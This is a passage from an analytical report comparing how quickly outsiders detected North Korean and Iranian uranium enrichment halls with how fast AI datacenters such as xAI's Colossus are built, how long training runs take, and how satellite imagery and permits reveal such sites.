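American intelligence agencies had suspected the site for much longer, so the public date overstates how long governments were unaware of it. Specialists continued to disagree about the site's purpose after 2018. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, argued in 2020 that Kangson was more likely a workshop for centrifuge parts. The question was largely settled only in September 2024, when North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges in what analysts took to be Kangson.

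It is unclear when the machines there first ran. Lewis and Lair estimate that the main hall could produce about 73 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for a significant quantity roughly every four and a half months. If the hall ran for even a few of the years before 2018, outsiders without access to secret intelligence had no response margin.

### North Korea's newer halls

Since 2024 the IAEA and independent analysts have spotted North Korean halls much earlier. Workers began an annex at Kangson in late February 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA* reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told his board on 3 June that the annex was externally complete. Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports signs that enrichment there began in January 2026. This implies a build time of about 23 months, including little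 more than three for the shell.

The next hall went up at Yongbyon. *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies' Beyond Parallel project, tracks its construction in satellite images. In mid-December 2024 workers dug square holes like those used for concrete footings. By April 2025 a steel frame and part of the roof were up, and by early June the exterior was largely complete. On 9 June Grossi told his board that the building's dimensions and features resembled Kangson's. Workers were still fitting out the interior in April 2026. On 3 June 2026 Kim toured a hall full of centrifuges, and the IAEA confirmed that it was the same building by matching the state photographs with its images of the construction.

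The IAEA therefore flagged the site less than six months after digging began, and about a year before there were pictures of centrifuges inside it. It could do so because North Korea had reused a layout that analysts knew. Within days of Grossi's first statement, Lewis and Lair published an estimate, based on the size of the roof, that the building could hold 24, 28 or 32 cascades, depending on how tightly North Korea packed them. The IAEA later put the figure at up to 28. The match was partly luck, because the estimate assumed the cascades stood on one floor and they turned out to stand on two. The power lines and cooling units also helped. A purpose-built hall needs little electricity compared with a datacenter, but it still needs a visible supply.

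Photographs give limited evidence about a suspected enrichment site. According to Financial News (2026), the IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges the new hall contains, how well they perform or how much they run. Before Kim's visit, Beyond Parallel had urged caution about calling any North Korean site nuclear without an inspection on the ground. It cited Kumchang-ni, a huge underground site that alarmed Washington in 1998. American inspectors visited the following year and found empty tunnels.

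North Korea built the exterior of its next extension even faster. In his statement of 18 November 2026, Grossi said that work on another extension to the original Yongbyon plant had started in mid-September and that the exterior was complete by late October, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Analysts were already watching this building, but six weeks would be very little time to find one in a satellite search of a whole country. *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026) notes that analysts at Zwirko's news service had reported the work in September, about two months before Grossi's statement.

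### How long a hall must run

Once a hall is working, its running time depends on the number and quality of its centrifuges, and on how enriched the uranium is when it goes in:

**running time = separative work needed for one significant quantity ÷ the hall's capacity per year**

A significant quantity of uranium-235 is 25 kg, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, the usual level for weapons. Making that much from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 SWU. The hall that Hecker saw had 2,000 machines of about 4 SWU a year each, or 8,000 SWU a year, so it would need 5,400 ÷ 8,000 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. This agrees closely with Hecker's own estimate that the hall, with its cascades rearranged, could produce up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year.

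Most of the effort in enriching uranium goes into the first few per cent, because so much uranium-238 has to come out at the beginning. A state with partly enriched uranium has already done much of the work.

| Starting material | Work for one significant quantity | Yongbyon hall of 2010 (8,000 SWU a year) | New Yongbyon hall (about 18,400 SWU a year with 28 cascades) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | About 5,400 SWU | 8 months | 3½ months |
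| Power-station fuel (3.5%) | About 1,500 SWU | 10 weeks | 1 month |
| Uranium at 60% | About 60 SWU | 3 days | About 1 day |

These figures assume that cascades run at full capacity without a break. Real operators would lose time rearranging the cascades and waiting for the first product to emerge. This delay matters most in the bottom row, where it could easily be longer than the enrichment itself. The 21 months at Natanz show how far a new plant can fall short of this ideal.

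The top row gives outsiders less time than a small plutonium reactor, which would have to run for about a year and a half. The running time falls further as a state adds halls. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation VERTIC that North Korea's total capacity, including the new building, is 90,900 SWU a year, or about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium. If all the halls are running, that is a significant quantity roughly every four weeks.

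### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

The bottom row of the table describes Iran's position. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that the IAEA had been inspecting. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) cites a UN assessment that Iran had accumulated more than 970 pounds (440 kg) of uranium enriched to 60% before the strikes. That is enough for about ten significant quantities after further enrichment. A hall with a tenth of the capacity that Hecker saw could enrich the material for one significant quantity in about a month.

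Iran would therefore need only a small hall, and nearly all the time available for detection would be construction time. The IAEA has very little information to work with. It reports in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) that at the end of July 2025 it reminded Iran that the IAEA aims to detect a missing significant quantity within one month, and told Iran that a check of the highly enriched uranium was already overdue. The agency had still not made that check by November 2026, sixteen months later.

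At Isfahan, one of three disputed sites, outsiders know that an enrichment plant exists but not where it is. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and agreed to an inspection on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026, in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex where Iran also stored enriched uranium. The IAEA has seen regular vehicle traffic at the complex's entrance in satellite images but cannot tell its purpose.

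Outsiders know where Pickaxe Mountain is, near Natanz, but not what Iran is doing inside it. Iran announced the site in 2020 as an underground plant for assembling centrifuges (Bermudez, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, 2026). Western intelligence agencies suspect an undeclared enrichment hall. Bermudez and colleagues studied six years of images and found the most road activity in 2026, but they could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain (CP24, *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site*, 2026). Iran has reportedly never answered the IAEA's requests for access.

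Visible work on a site near Behjatabad, about halfway between Natanz and Isfahan, started in December 2025, and a road to the future tunnels appeared within a month. The Institute for Science and International Security publicly identified the site in November 2026, about eleven months after work began, even though this may be the most closely watched region in the world. The site's purpose is still unknown, and it may well have nothing to do with uranium. Sam Lair, who co-wrote the Yongbyon estimate, told Cook that the tunnel entrances look like those of Iranian missile bases, and that it is too early to say what the site is for.

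### Does "nuclear" mean years?

Iran and North Korea each took a decade or more to build a first enrichment plant. Iran needed two decades to get from its first drawings to an operating plant at Natanz, and North Korea needed at least one to get from Khan's help to its 2010 enrichment hall. Countries that already have the machines and the people to run them have needed much less time.

| Hall | Work began | First public identification | First operation | Share of build time gone at identification |
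|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | About 2000 | August 2002 | February 2007 (main plant) | About a third |
| Fordow | 2006–07 | September 2009 | December 2011 | 50–60% |
| Yongbyon, first hall | April 2009 | November 2010 | November 2010, by North Korea's account | All |
| Kangson, main hall | By 2002 | 2018 | Unclear | Probably all |
| Kangson annex | February 2024 | By June 2024 | January 2026 | About 15% |
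| Yongbyon, new building | December 2024 | June 2025 | Unconfirmed; centrifuges in place by June 2026 | A third at most |

Three North Korean halls took 18 to 23 months to go from first work to installed or operating centrifuges. This was less than half the time Yongbyon's first reactor took, but more than four times the 122 days Musk gave for Colossus. If the 2010 hall had started enriching natural uranium as soon as Hecker left, it could have produced a significant quantity 27 months after first work. A reactor built at Hanford's wartime speed would have needed about as long, but North Korea built the hall with far fewer workers.

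Construction speed is a poor predictor of how early outsiders noticed a hall. They identified the Kangson annex early even though it was built quickly, while Fordow took more than twice as long and was still half built before the public heard of it. It mattered more whether analysts were already watching the site and whether anything was visible from above. Analysts were already watching the site of the 2009 hall, but there was nothing to see from above.

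Fitting out the halls took longer than building their shells. The new shells took between six weeks and six months, while the fitting-out, mostly out of sight, took about a year at Yongbyon and nineteen months at Kangson. Nobody outside knows why the interiors took so long. Hecker thought the main limit on building more halls was the supply of special materials and parts. If he was right, North Korea was installing centrifuges about as fast as it could make them. In that case, a state with a few thousand finished centrifuges in storage could fill a hall much faster than any in the table, and the years that people associate with nuclear programmes would have passed before construction began.

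## How long AI datacenters take to build

The 122 days xAI took to build Colossus cover little more than installing and connecting the chips, because the building in Memphis already existed and other companies had made the chips. This is similar to the case of a state with finished centrifuges in storage. Developers that start on an empty field usually need a year or two before their first chips run.

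### Colossus, step by step

In December 2023 a holding company bought an Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis for $35 million, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything* in the newsletter infrastructureresearch. The factory had about 73,000 square metres of floor space and had been empty since 2020. xAI leased it.

The research group Epoch AI reconstructs the history of large AI sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. The Memphis chamber of commerce announced the project on 5 June.

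The chips came in racks, which are cabinets full of servers. NVIDIA (2024) reports that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor, but gives neither date. Musk posted on 22 July 2024 that training was under way in Memphis, which would put the first rack's arrival around 3 July. Epoch estimates that 25,000 chips were running by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September. The 19 days must refer to an early part of the cluster, because counting back from the full 100,000 chips would put the first rack's arrival on 14 August, when 25,000 chips were already running.

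Epoch dates the 100,000 chips to the day Musk announced them, so it probably relies on his post rather than on independent evidence that every chip was working that day. Lockwood, who keeps notes on large supercomputers, mentions rumours that xAI did not design the factory's four halls of 25,000 chips each to run as a single system.

xAI then doubled the cluster to about 200,000 chips, in roughly 92 days by the company's account, which Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* repeats. Counting from 2 September, the 92 days would end on 3 December 2024. Epoch dates the 200,000 chips to 17 February 2025, which is 168 days after the first announcement. xAI may have started its count in mid-November, or it may have stopped the count when the chips were installed and not when they were all in use.

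### When did the 122 days begin?

The records suggest three possible starting points.

| Possible start | Time to 25,000 chips (11 August 2024) | Time to 100,000 chips (2 September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the factory, December 2023 | About 8 months | About 9 months |
| First visible site work, 24 April 2024 | 109 days | 131 days |
| Public announcement, 5 June 2024 | 67 days | 89 days |

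Counting back 122 days from 2 September gives 3 May 2024. Of the three starts, only the first visible work, nine days earlier, is close to that date. The newsletter's figure of six months of building by June seems to be measured from the purchase, since Epoch's timeline begins only in late April. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, reported that xAI had selected the site only in June. That can't be right if work there began in April, so he may have mistaken the date of the announcement for the date of the decision.

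Measured the same way as the reactors and enrichment halls, Colossus took at most 109 days to build, or about three and a half months. If training began on 22 July, it took 89 days. The full 100,000-chip cluster took at least 131 days. Musk's figure is therefore slightly too short for the full cluster and too long for its first part, but these differences are small compared with the years it takes to build a reactor.

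### What the figure leaves out

The larger problem is that the building's shell already existed before April 2024. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, acknowledges in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that xAI reused the shell of an existing factory. It then compares xAI's speed with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW datacenter on an empty site. Comparing a conversion with a new building exaggerates how much faster xAI worked.

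The 122 days also exclude the search for a site and the manufacture of the chips. Hetzner notes that xAI got some of its chips sooner by taking ones that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. A buyer without a sister company to take chips from might have had to wait in a queue.

Permanent power came later. In July 2024 the factory had only 8 MW of grid power, according to Lockwood, while Epoch estimates that 100,000 chips need 139 MW before cooling. xAI covered the gap with on-site gas turbines. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal power company, approved 150 MW of grid power on 7 November, two months after Musk announced that the cluster was finished.

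A company that decided today to copy Colossus would therefore need much longer than 122 days, unless it already had a building, chips and generators. Outsiders who watch only the construction site would still see just the last few months of the work.

### Colossus 2

SpaceX claims an even shorter time, 91 days, for the first cluster at xAI's second Memphis site. The dated images indicate that the whole build took longer. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, workers began clearing land next to an existing warehouse on 28 February 2025, and the first cluster was online by 19 October, 233 days later. SpaceX doesn't say when its count begins, but it probably covers only installing the chips and their equipment.

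The first cluster may have started running before October. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported in September, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, that 200 MW was already running. Epoch's image from 8 September shows enough cooling equipment for 200 MW, but also gas turbines that were not yet fully connected. The cluster probably took between six and a half and eight months to build.

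Despite the apparent slowdown, xAI built Colossus 2 at about the same speed as Colossus when the two are compared at equal size. Colossus 2's first cluster had 239 MW of IT power (the electricity that the computing hardware can draw), compared with 35 MW for the first 25,000 chips at Colossus. Colossus took between seven and ten months from first site work to reach a size similar to that of Colossus 2's first cluster, depending on whether xAI's 92 days or Epoch's February date is right.

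### Epoch's study of build times

xAI is an unusual builder, so its two sites say little about the industry. Epoch AI also compared construction times at large American campuses that belong to Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. It dated three milestones at each: the first visible clearing or construction, the first sign of operation, and the point at which facility power reaches 1 GW.

Epoch's date of first operation is partly an assumption. When Epoch has no direct evidence of the date, it adds 150 days to the completion of the roof to allow for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch waits until there is evidence of both. The 150-day lag may be typical, but it is longer than Colossus took to build. A company that fitted out a building in two months would appear about three months slower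 than it was, unless permits or company statements revealed the earlier date. Epoch's start dates and 1 GW dates do not depend on this assumption, though they have gaps because images and filings arrive irregularly.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW. The 1-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. Epoch expected five sites to pass 1 GW during 2026.

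Epoch's newer figures are mostly for IT power. To estimate facility power, Epoch multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information about a site. The right-hand column shows the result of applying those multipliers to Epoch's dated figures, the November 2026 ranking in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, and a separate Epoch listing from about the same time.

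| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | January 2026 | Passed 1 GW between 9 February and 23 March 2026 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2026 | Passed 1 GW between 6 April and 15 June 2026 |
| Microsoft Fayetteville, Georgia | March 2026, borderline | Still below 1 GW in autumn 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | Still below 1 GW in autumn 2026 |
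| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | July 2026 | Passed 1 GW between mid-April and early November 2026 |

Four of the five sites missed their planned dates, and the fifth, Abilene, may have been on time. New Carlisle was only one to two months late. Colossus 2, the fastest known build to 1 GW, still took only 13 to 15½ months instead of the planned 12.

Before April 2026, Teslarati reported Musk's claim that Colossus 2 was already the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch estimated that it had 239 MW of IT power in January. According to SpaceX's filing, the two Memphis sites together had about 1 GW of installed chips at the end of March. Colossus accounted for roughly 300 MW of that, which leaves roughly 700 MW for Colossus 2. Musk may have been counting power that the site could eventually supply, but it didn't yet have enough chips to use a gigawatt.

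These dates are approximate. Epoch expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its separate listing gives Colossus 2 a capacity of 1,246 MW, while the November ranking gives 946 MW. An error of that size could easily shift the 1 GW date by a few months.

### The ordinary case

*The Compute Coalition* (2026), by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimates the typical time from project approval to running chips in ten countries, including about 24 months in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude early planning and land permits. Approval may come before any digging, so the visible part of construction can be shorter. The first 147 MW at OpenAI's Abilene site was running in 13 months, though SemiAnalysis' estimate for that group of builders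 is closer to 15.

Construction seems to be getting faster. SynMax, which sells satellite-based tracking of construction sites, studied 138 American projects due to open in 2025. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports that the median build took five months less than the company's older baseline, and that very large campuses went up as quickly as smaller ones. It attributes the speed to standard designs and prefabricated parts.

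Meta had the fastest project in SynMax's data. It put chips in large fabric tents while workers were still finishing the permanent buildings, and the first structures stood eight weeks after land clearing began. SynMax excluded the tents from its medians as outliers, but they matter for detection because they show that a builder on open land doesn't have to wait for a conventional building. Meta's other projects were no faster than average.

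### Are the 2026 projects late?

SynMax's next analysis seems to point the other way. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that SynMax had found almost 40% of American datacenter projects due that year at risk of running more than three months late. Delfineo (2026), which summarises the article, adds that more than 60% of the projects planned for 2027 had not started construction. The 40% figure is a forecast made in the spring, not a count of delays at the end of the year. SynMax also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells early warnings that a site is behind schedule.

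OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy denied that their sites were late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The dispute is partly about what they had promised. In Shackelford County, Texas, SynMax saw only one of ten planned buildings under construction in early April, and compared this with a late-2026 delivery date for the whole 1.4 GW campus. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives that date for the first building only, and projects that the whole campus will be finished at the end of 2028. On that schedule, the first building might be a few months late, but the other nine were never due in 2026.

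In a second, more widely quoted estimate, the data company Sightline Climate warned in February 2026 that up to half of the world's projects due that year could be delayed, because up to 11 GW of the planned capacity showed no sign of construction and a typical build takes 12 to 18 months (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis strongly dispute this in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, arguing that such counts include speculative projects that never had financing, equipment or a grid connection. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for the big cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5% for rented ones. SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, so it isn't neutral either.

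SynMax's figures support SemiAnalysis on this point. Nearly 600 projects, totaling over 30 GW, once had announced opening dates in 2026, and SynMax now expects about 200 of them, totaling around 10 GW, to open that year. Most of the shortfall comes from projects that have been announced but not started, and their failure to open doesn't show that construction is slow. Construction can become five months faster while many projects still miss dates that were unrealistic from the start.

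### What holds a site up

Delays do happen, as at a small site in New Jersey. In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a datacenter there for the cloud company Nebius within four months. The shell went up very quickly, but suppliers delivered equipment late and the power and cooling systems took far longer. The interior also took longer than the shell at North Korea's enrichment halls. About 25 MW of the datacenter was ready in October, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the rest followed in January or February 2026. They still consider this total of ten to eleven months very fast for the industry.

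Getting electricity is usually the hardest part. In Memphis, the city utility takes 12 to 18 months to build a substation, which converts high-voltage power for local use, and a site outside its current plans can wait two to three years (infrastructureresearch). xAI built its own substation at Colossus in 97 days. In most of Britain, a grid connection can take five years or more, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

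Developers can avoid the queue by generating their own power, but turbines are scarce too. Tom's Hardware reports that turbines ordered in 2025 have delivery dates between 2028 and 2030. Fuel supply can also delay on-site power. In April 2026, Epoch projected that construction at OpenAI's site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, would finish at the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis now expects no power there before 2029, because regulators have held up the gas pipeline.

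Transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, are also often in short supply, and manufacturers build the largest ones to order. SemiAnalysis suspects that the explosion of one transformer contributed to months of delay at a site in Denton, Texas. Builders are also short of electricians and pipe fitters, and labour costs at remote sites have risen by as much as 30%.

Whether these bottlenecks lengthen the detection window depends on when they occur. If a developer waits two years for a grid connection before breaking ground, there is no construction for satellites to photograph during the wait, and the visible build may then be quick. If it puts up the building first and then waits for power, outsiders have two more years to detect the site. The shortages mainly affect companies that compete for equipment on the open market, whereas a government could give its own project priority.

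### How long training takes

A finished cluster still has to train a model. For a given amount of computation, the running time depends on the size of the cluster:

**days of training = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of capacity used × 86,400)**

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision commonly used for training, and a large run uses perhaps 40% of that. The table applies these figures to Colossus at 100,000 chips and to Colossus 2 at its estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June 2026.

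| Size of training run | Colossus, September 2024 | Colossus 2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 6 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 2½ days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 9½ months | 26 days |

The times assume that the whole site works on one model without interruption. Companies often divide a site between several jobs or customers, and by mid-2026 xAI was sharing Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor.

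Developers have generally used larger clusters to train larger models rather than to finish sooner. In 2024, Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 H100 chips for about 31 million chip-hours, or about 80 days. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model the same year in under two months on only 2,048 chips. Both times cover the main training run and exclude most of the experiments before it and the refinement after it.

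Companies publish less about newer runs. In May 2026, SpaceX disclosed that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026), but it gave no start date. Two to three months is a reasonable guess for a large run, but it rests on evidence that is already two years old. Refinement has since become a bigger part of the work, so a finished model could well take longer.

Colossus gives a rough figure for the whole sequence, from site work to a released model. xAI used it to train Grok 3, which it released on 17 February 2025, 299 days (almost ten months) after the first visible site work. If training began on 22 July 2024, the initial build took about three of those months, and xAI spent the other seven expanding the cluster and training and testing the model. The detection window was shorter than ten months if the model was dangerous before its release, but it was probably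 still well over 122 days.

But the time needed to run a fixed amount of computation is shrinking quickly. Epoch finds that the IT power of the largest AI datacenter has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and newer chips do more computation per megawatt. A government worried about any model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have had about a month after Colossus was complete before it could train one, but would have less than three days with Colossus 2.

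### New buildings and conversions compared

The build times in the table start from the first site work, as far as the records allow. The time to reach about 200 MW of IT power is listed separately, because a site that opens with a few thousand chips can start operating sooner than one that opens with a hundred thousand. For the last two sites, the dates are planned handovers of the first building, which come before the chips run.

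| Site | Type | First site work | Build time | Time to about 200 MW of IT power | Time to 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Converted factory | April 2024 | At most 3½ months | 7–10 months | Not reached |
| Colossus 2 | Converted warehouse, later new buildings | February 2025 | 6½–8 months | 6½–8 months | 13–15½ months |
| Nebius, New Jersey | New | About March 2025 | About 7 months, for 25 MW | Unknown | Smaller site |
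| Stargate Abilene | New | Spring 2024 | 13–15 months | 18–21 months | 2–2½ years |
| Stargate Milam County, Texas | New | Mid-2025 | First handover planned for October 2026 | Unknown | Whole site projected for late 2028 |
| Stargate Shackelford County | New | Mid-2025 | First handover planned for late 2026; SynMax thought 2027 more likely | Unknown | Whole site projected for late 2028 |

The two conversions reached 200 MW in about half the time Abilene needed. Using existing buildings explains some of the difference, but xAI also supplied its own power and accepted unusual costs and legal risks to save time, so the table can't show how much of the difference came from reusing buildings.

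The six sites in the table don't show how fast a secret datacenter could be built, because their developers all worked openly. They announced their plans, filed at least some permits and hired on the open market. A secret project might take longer because it would have to give up much of the help that comes from working openly, or it might go faster if a government had already stockpiled chips and could ignore the permits.

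## How soon satellite images and public records reveal a datacenter

To learn about a new AI datacenter, outsiders have to find the site, recognise what it is and estimate how much computing it can do. Checking on a known site takes a few days if the sky is clear. Finding an unknown one can take longer than xAI needed to build Colossus. The researchers who do this publicly have usually first learned of the site from a newspaper, a permit or the company itself.

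### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of large AI datacenters, and its *Methodology* explains how staff add a site.

Epoch's staff begin with a lead, usually from company announcements, news reports, social media or other people's databases. The New York Times, for example, first alerted Epoch to Amazon's datacenters in Mississippi. Satellite images sometimes produce leads too. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, the staff came across Amazon and Microsoft datacenters in the same business park.

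A lead may name only a city or county, so the next step is to find the exact place. In the Mississippi case, Epoch had read that the buildings were in Madison County. Its staff searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon datacenter in Indiana that they already knew. When such a search fails, they use AI tools to look for permits and other documents that give an address.

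The construction dates come mostly from Sentinel-2, a group of European satellites whose images are free. These satellites pass over most places at middle latitudes every two or three days, though clouds spoil many of the pictures. Each pixel is ten metres wide, which is small enough to show when workers cleared the land or put on a roof but too large to show a cooling fan.

To see cooling fans, Epoch needs commercial satellite images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less. It buys existing images or pays a satellite company to take new ones, so the images arrive at irregular intervals. Epoch looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a modern AI datacenter from a warehouse or a factory.

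Finally, the staff count the cooling units and turn the count into an estimate of IT power:

**IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system must also remove. Epoch estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, and a permit for the building implied almost exactly the same figure.

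The true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, because the same cooling equipment removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch hasn't seen errors that large. When it could check the model's estimates against another figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These comparisons slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted the model partly to fit the same figures.

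Misidentifying the equipment can cause a bigger error. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its capacity at 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips, but the model doesn't work on them because they have no obvious external fans.

Permits and company statements help catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Epoch had six separate figures for the facility power of one building, from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW as the most reliable. Permits can also reveal a site's planned size before it has any equipment to count, but not every local government publishes them, and companies change their plans.

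Epoch's catalogue covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the added capacity had probably not been secret. Epoch starts with the largest sites, has concentrated on the United States, and mostly leaves out datacenters that opened before 2024, so a gap in the catalogue is weak evidence that anyone is hiding something.

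### Horinger, a test outside the United States

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a datacenter campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. American analysts can't rely on county permit files there, so the site is a better test of satellite images than Memphis or Abilene. Epoch published its estimate in November in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

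The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, so Cottier and Bye could not tell what a building was for from its shape. In the northern zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour had no visible cooling equipment. The roofs in the southern zone had far more cooling equipment. AI servers can draw over ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings probably held no powerful AI chips. They counted four buildings in the other two zones and estimated their IT power at 286 MW.

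Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that satellites can spot construction but are unlikely to distinguish AI datacenters from other datacenters. The cooling at Horinger plausibly did distinguish them, which partly resolves this doubt. But Cottier and Bye also had Huawei documents describing servers designed for training large models, and nobody has confirmed from inside the buildings which ones contain these servers.

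The images gave some evidence that three of the four buildings were operating. Water vapour hung above at least one cooling tower, and some fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, which appear when a fan is spinning because a satellite can record each colour at a slightly different moment. For the fourth building, Epoch used a local government notice from September 2026 and allowed three more months for workers to install the servers.

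The number of chips inside is harder to estimate. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use, and estimated that there were about 113,000 working chips. They put the computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000), about a fourteenth of Colossus 2's.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in Epoch's catalogue, projects only 216 MW of IT power from the same four buildings once all of them are running. The figure is lower because only about 76% of the server racks in the Horinger area are reportedly in use, and 76% of 286 MW is about 217 MW. Images of the roofs could not have shown the share of racks in use, so the estimate depends on information from the ground.

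Uncertainty about the chips makes the length of a training run uncertain. At the rates in the previous section, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 20 days on 141,000 H100-equivalents and about 80 days on 36,000. Even if an inspector knew the exact day the chips started running, their estimate of when such a run could finish would span two months, half the time xAI took to build Colossus.

Horinger shows that analysts can follow a datacenter's construction without the owner's cooperation once they know its location. In August 2026 they saw one further building going up, which they expect to be fully operating in February 2028. Outsiders have had about eighteen months' notice of that building because they were already watching the site, as the IAEA was when it spotted North Korea's newest enrichment halls early. The case does not show how fast outsiders can discover a Chinese datacenter, because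 Epoch was not trying to find it quickly. An official ceremony marked the start of work on 8 October 2023, and Epoch published its report three years later, when the first building had been running for at least seventeen months.

Less is known about other Chinese sites. Epoch AI lists a campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, at 123,000 H100-equivalents, but its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that the chips are "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A government trying to enforce an agreement would need to know whom to ask about the chips.

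### Ajman, a site that the images showed first

Satellites photographed the beginnings of a datacenter in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, more than five months before its builder announced it. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) compared the images with the builder's statements.

An image from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units on open ground, near a housing development under construction. On 15 October, the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had broken ground there on a 100 MW datacenter. An image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and freshly disturbed earth, which is consistent with the announcement.

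The May 2024 image was taken 165 days before the announcement, a longer period than the 122 days Musk gave for all of Colossus. Anyone who waited for Khazna's press release would have lost those 165 days of the detection window. But FAS knew what the yards were for only because it looked at the image after the announcement. An analyst in May 2024 would have seen two building yards beside a housing estate and had no particular reason to think of AI.

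Khazna's later statements overstated its progress instead. On 21 April 2025 the company said that the datacenter's steel structures were complete. An image taken on 3 April shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and FAS found that the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that the company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". In October 2024 Khazna also promised that the datacenter would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by the following April it had pushed the first phase back to December 2026.

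A government that planned around Khazna's first date would have expected the datacenter more than a year too early. That is a safer mistake than expecting it too late, but it could lead officials to drop slower measures that would still have had time to work. Images of the foundations would have let them correct the schedule.

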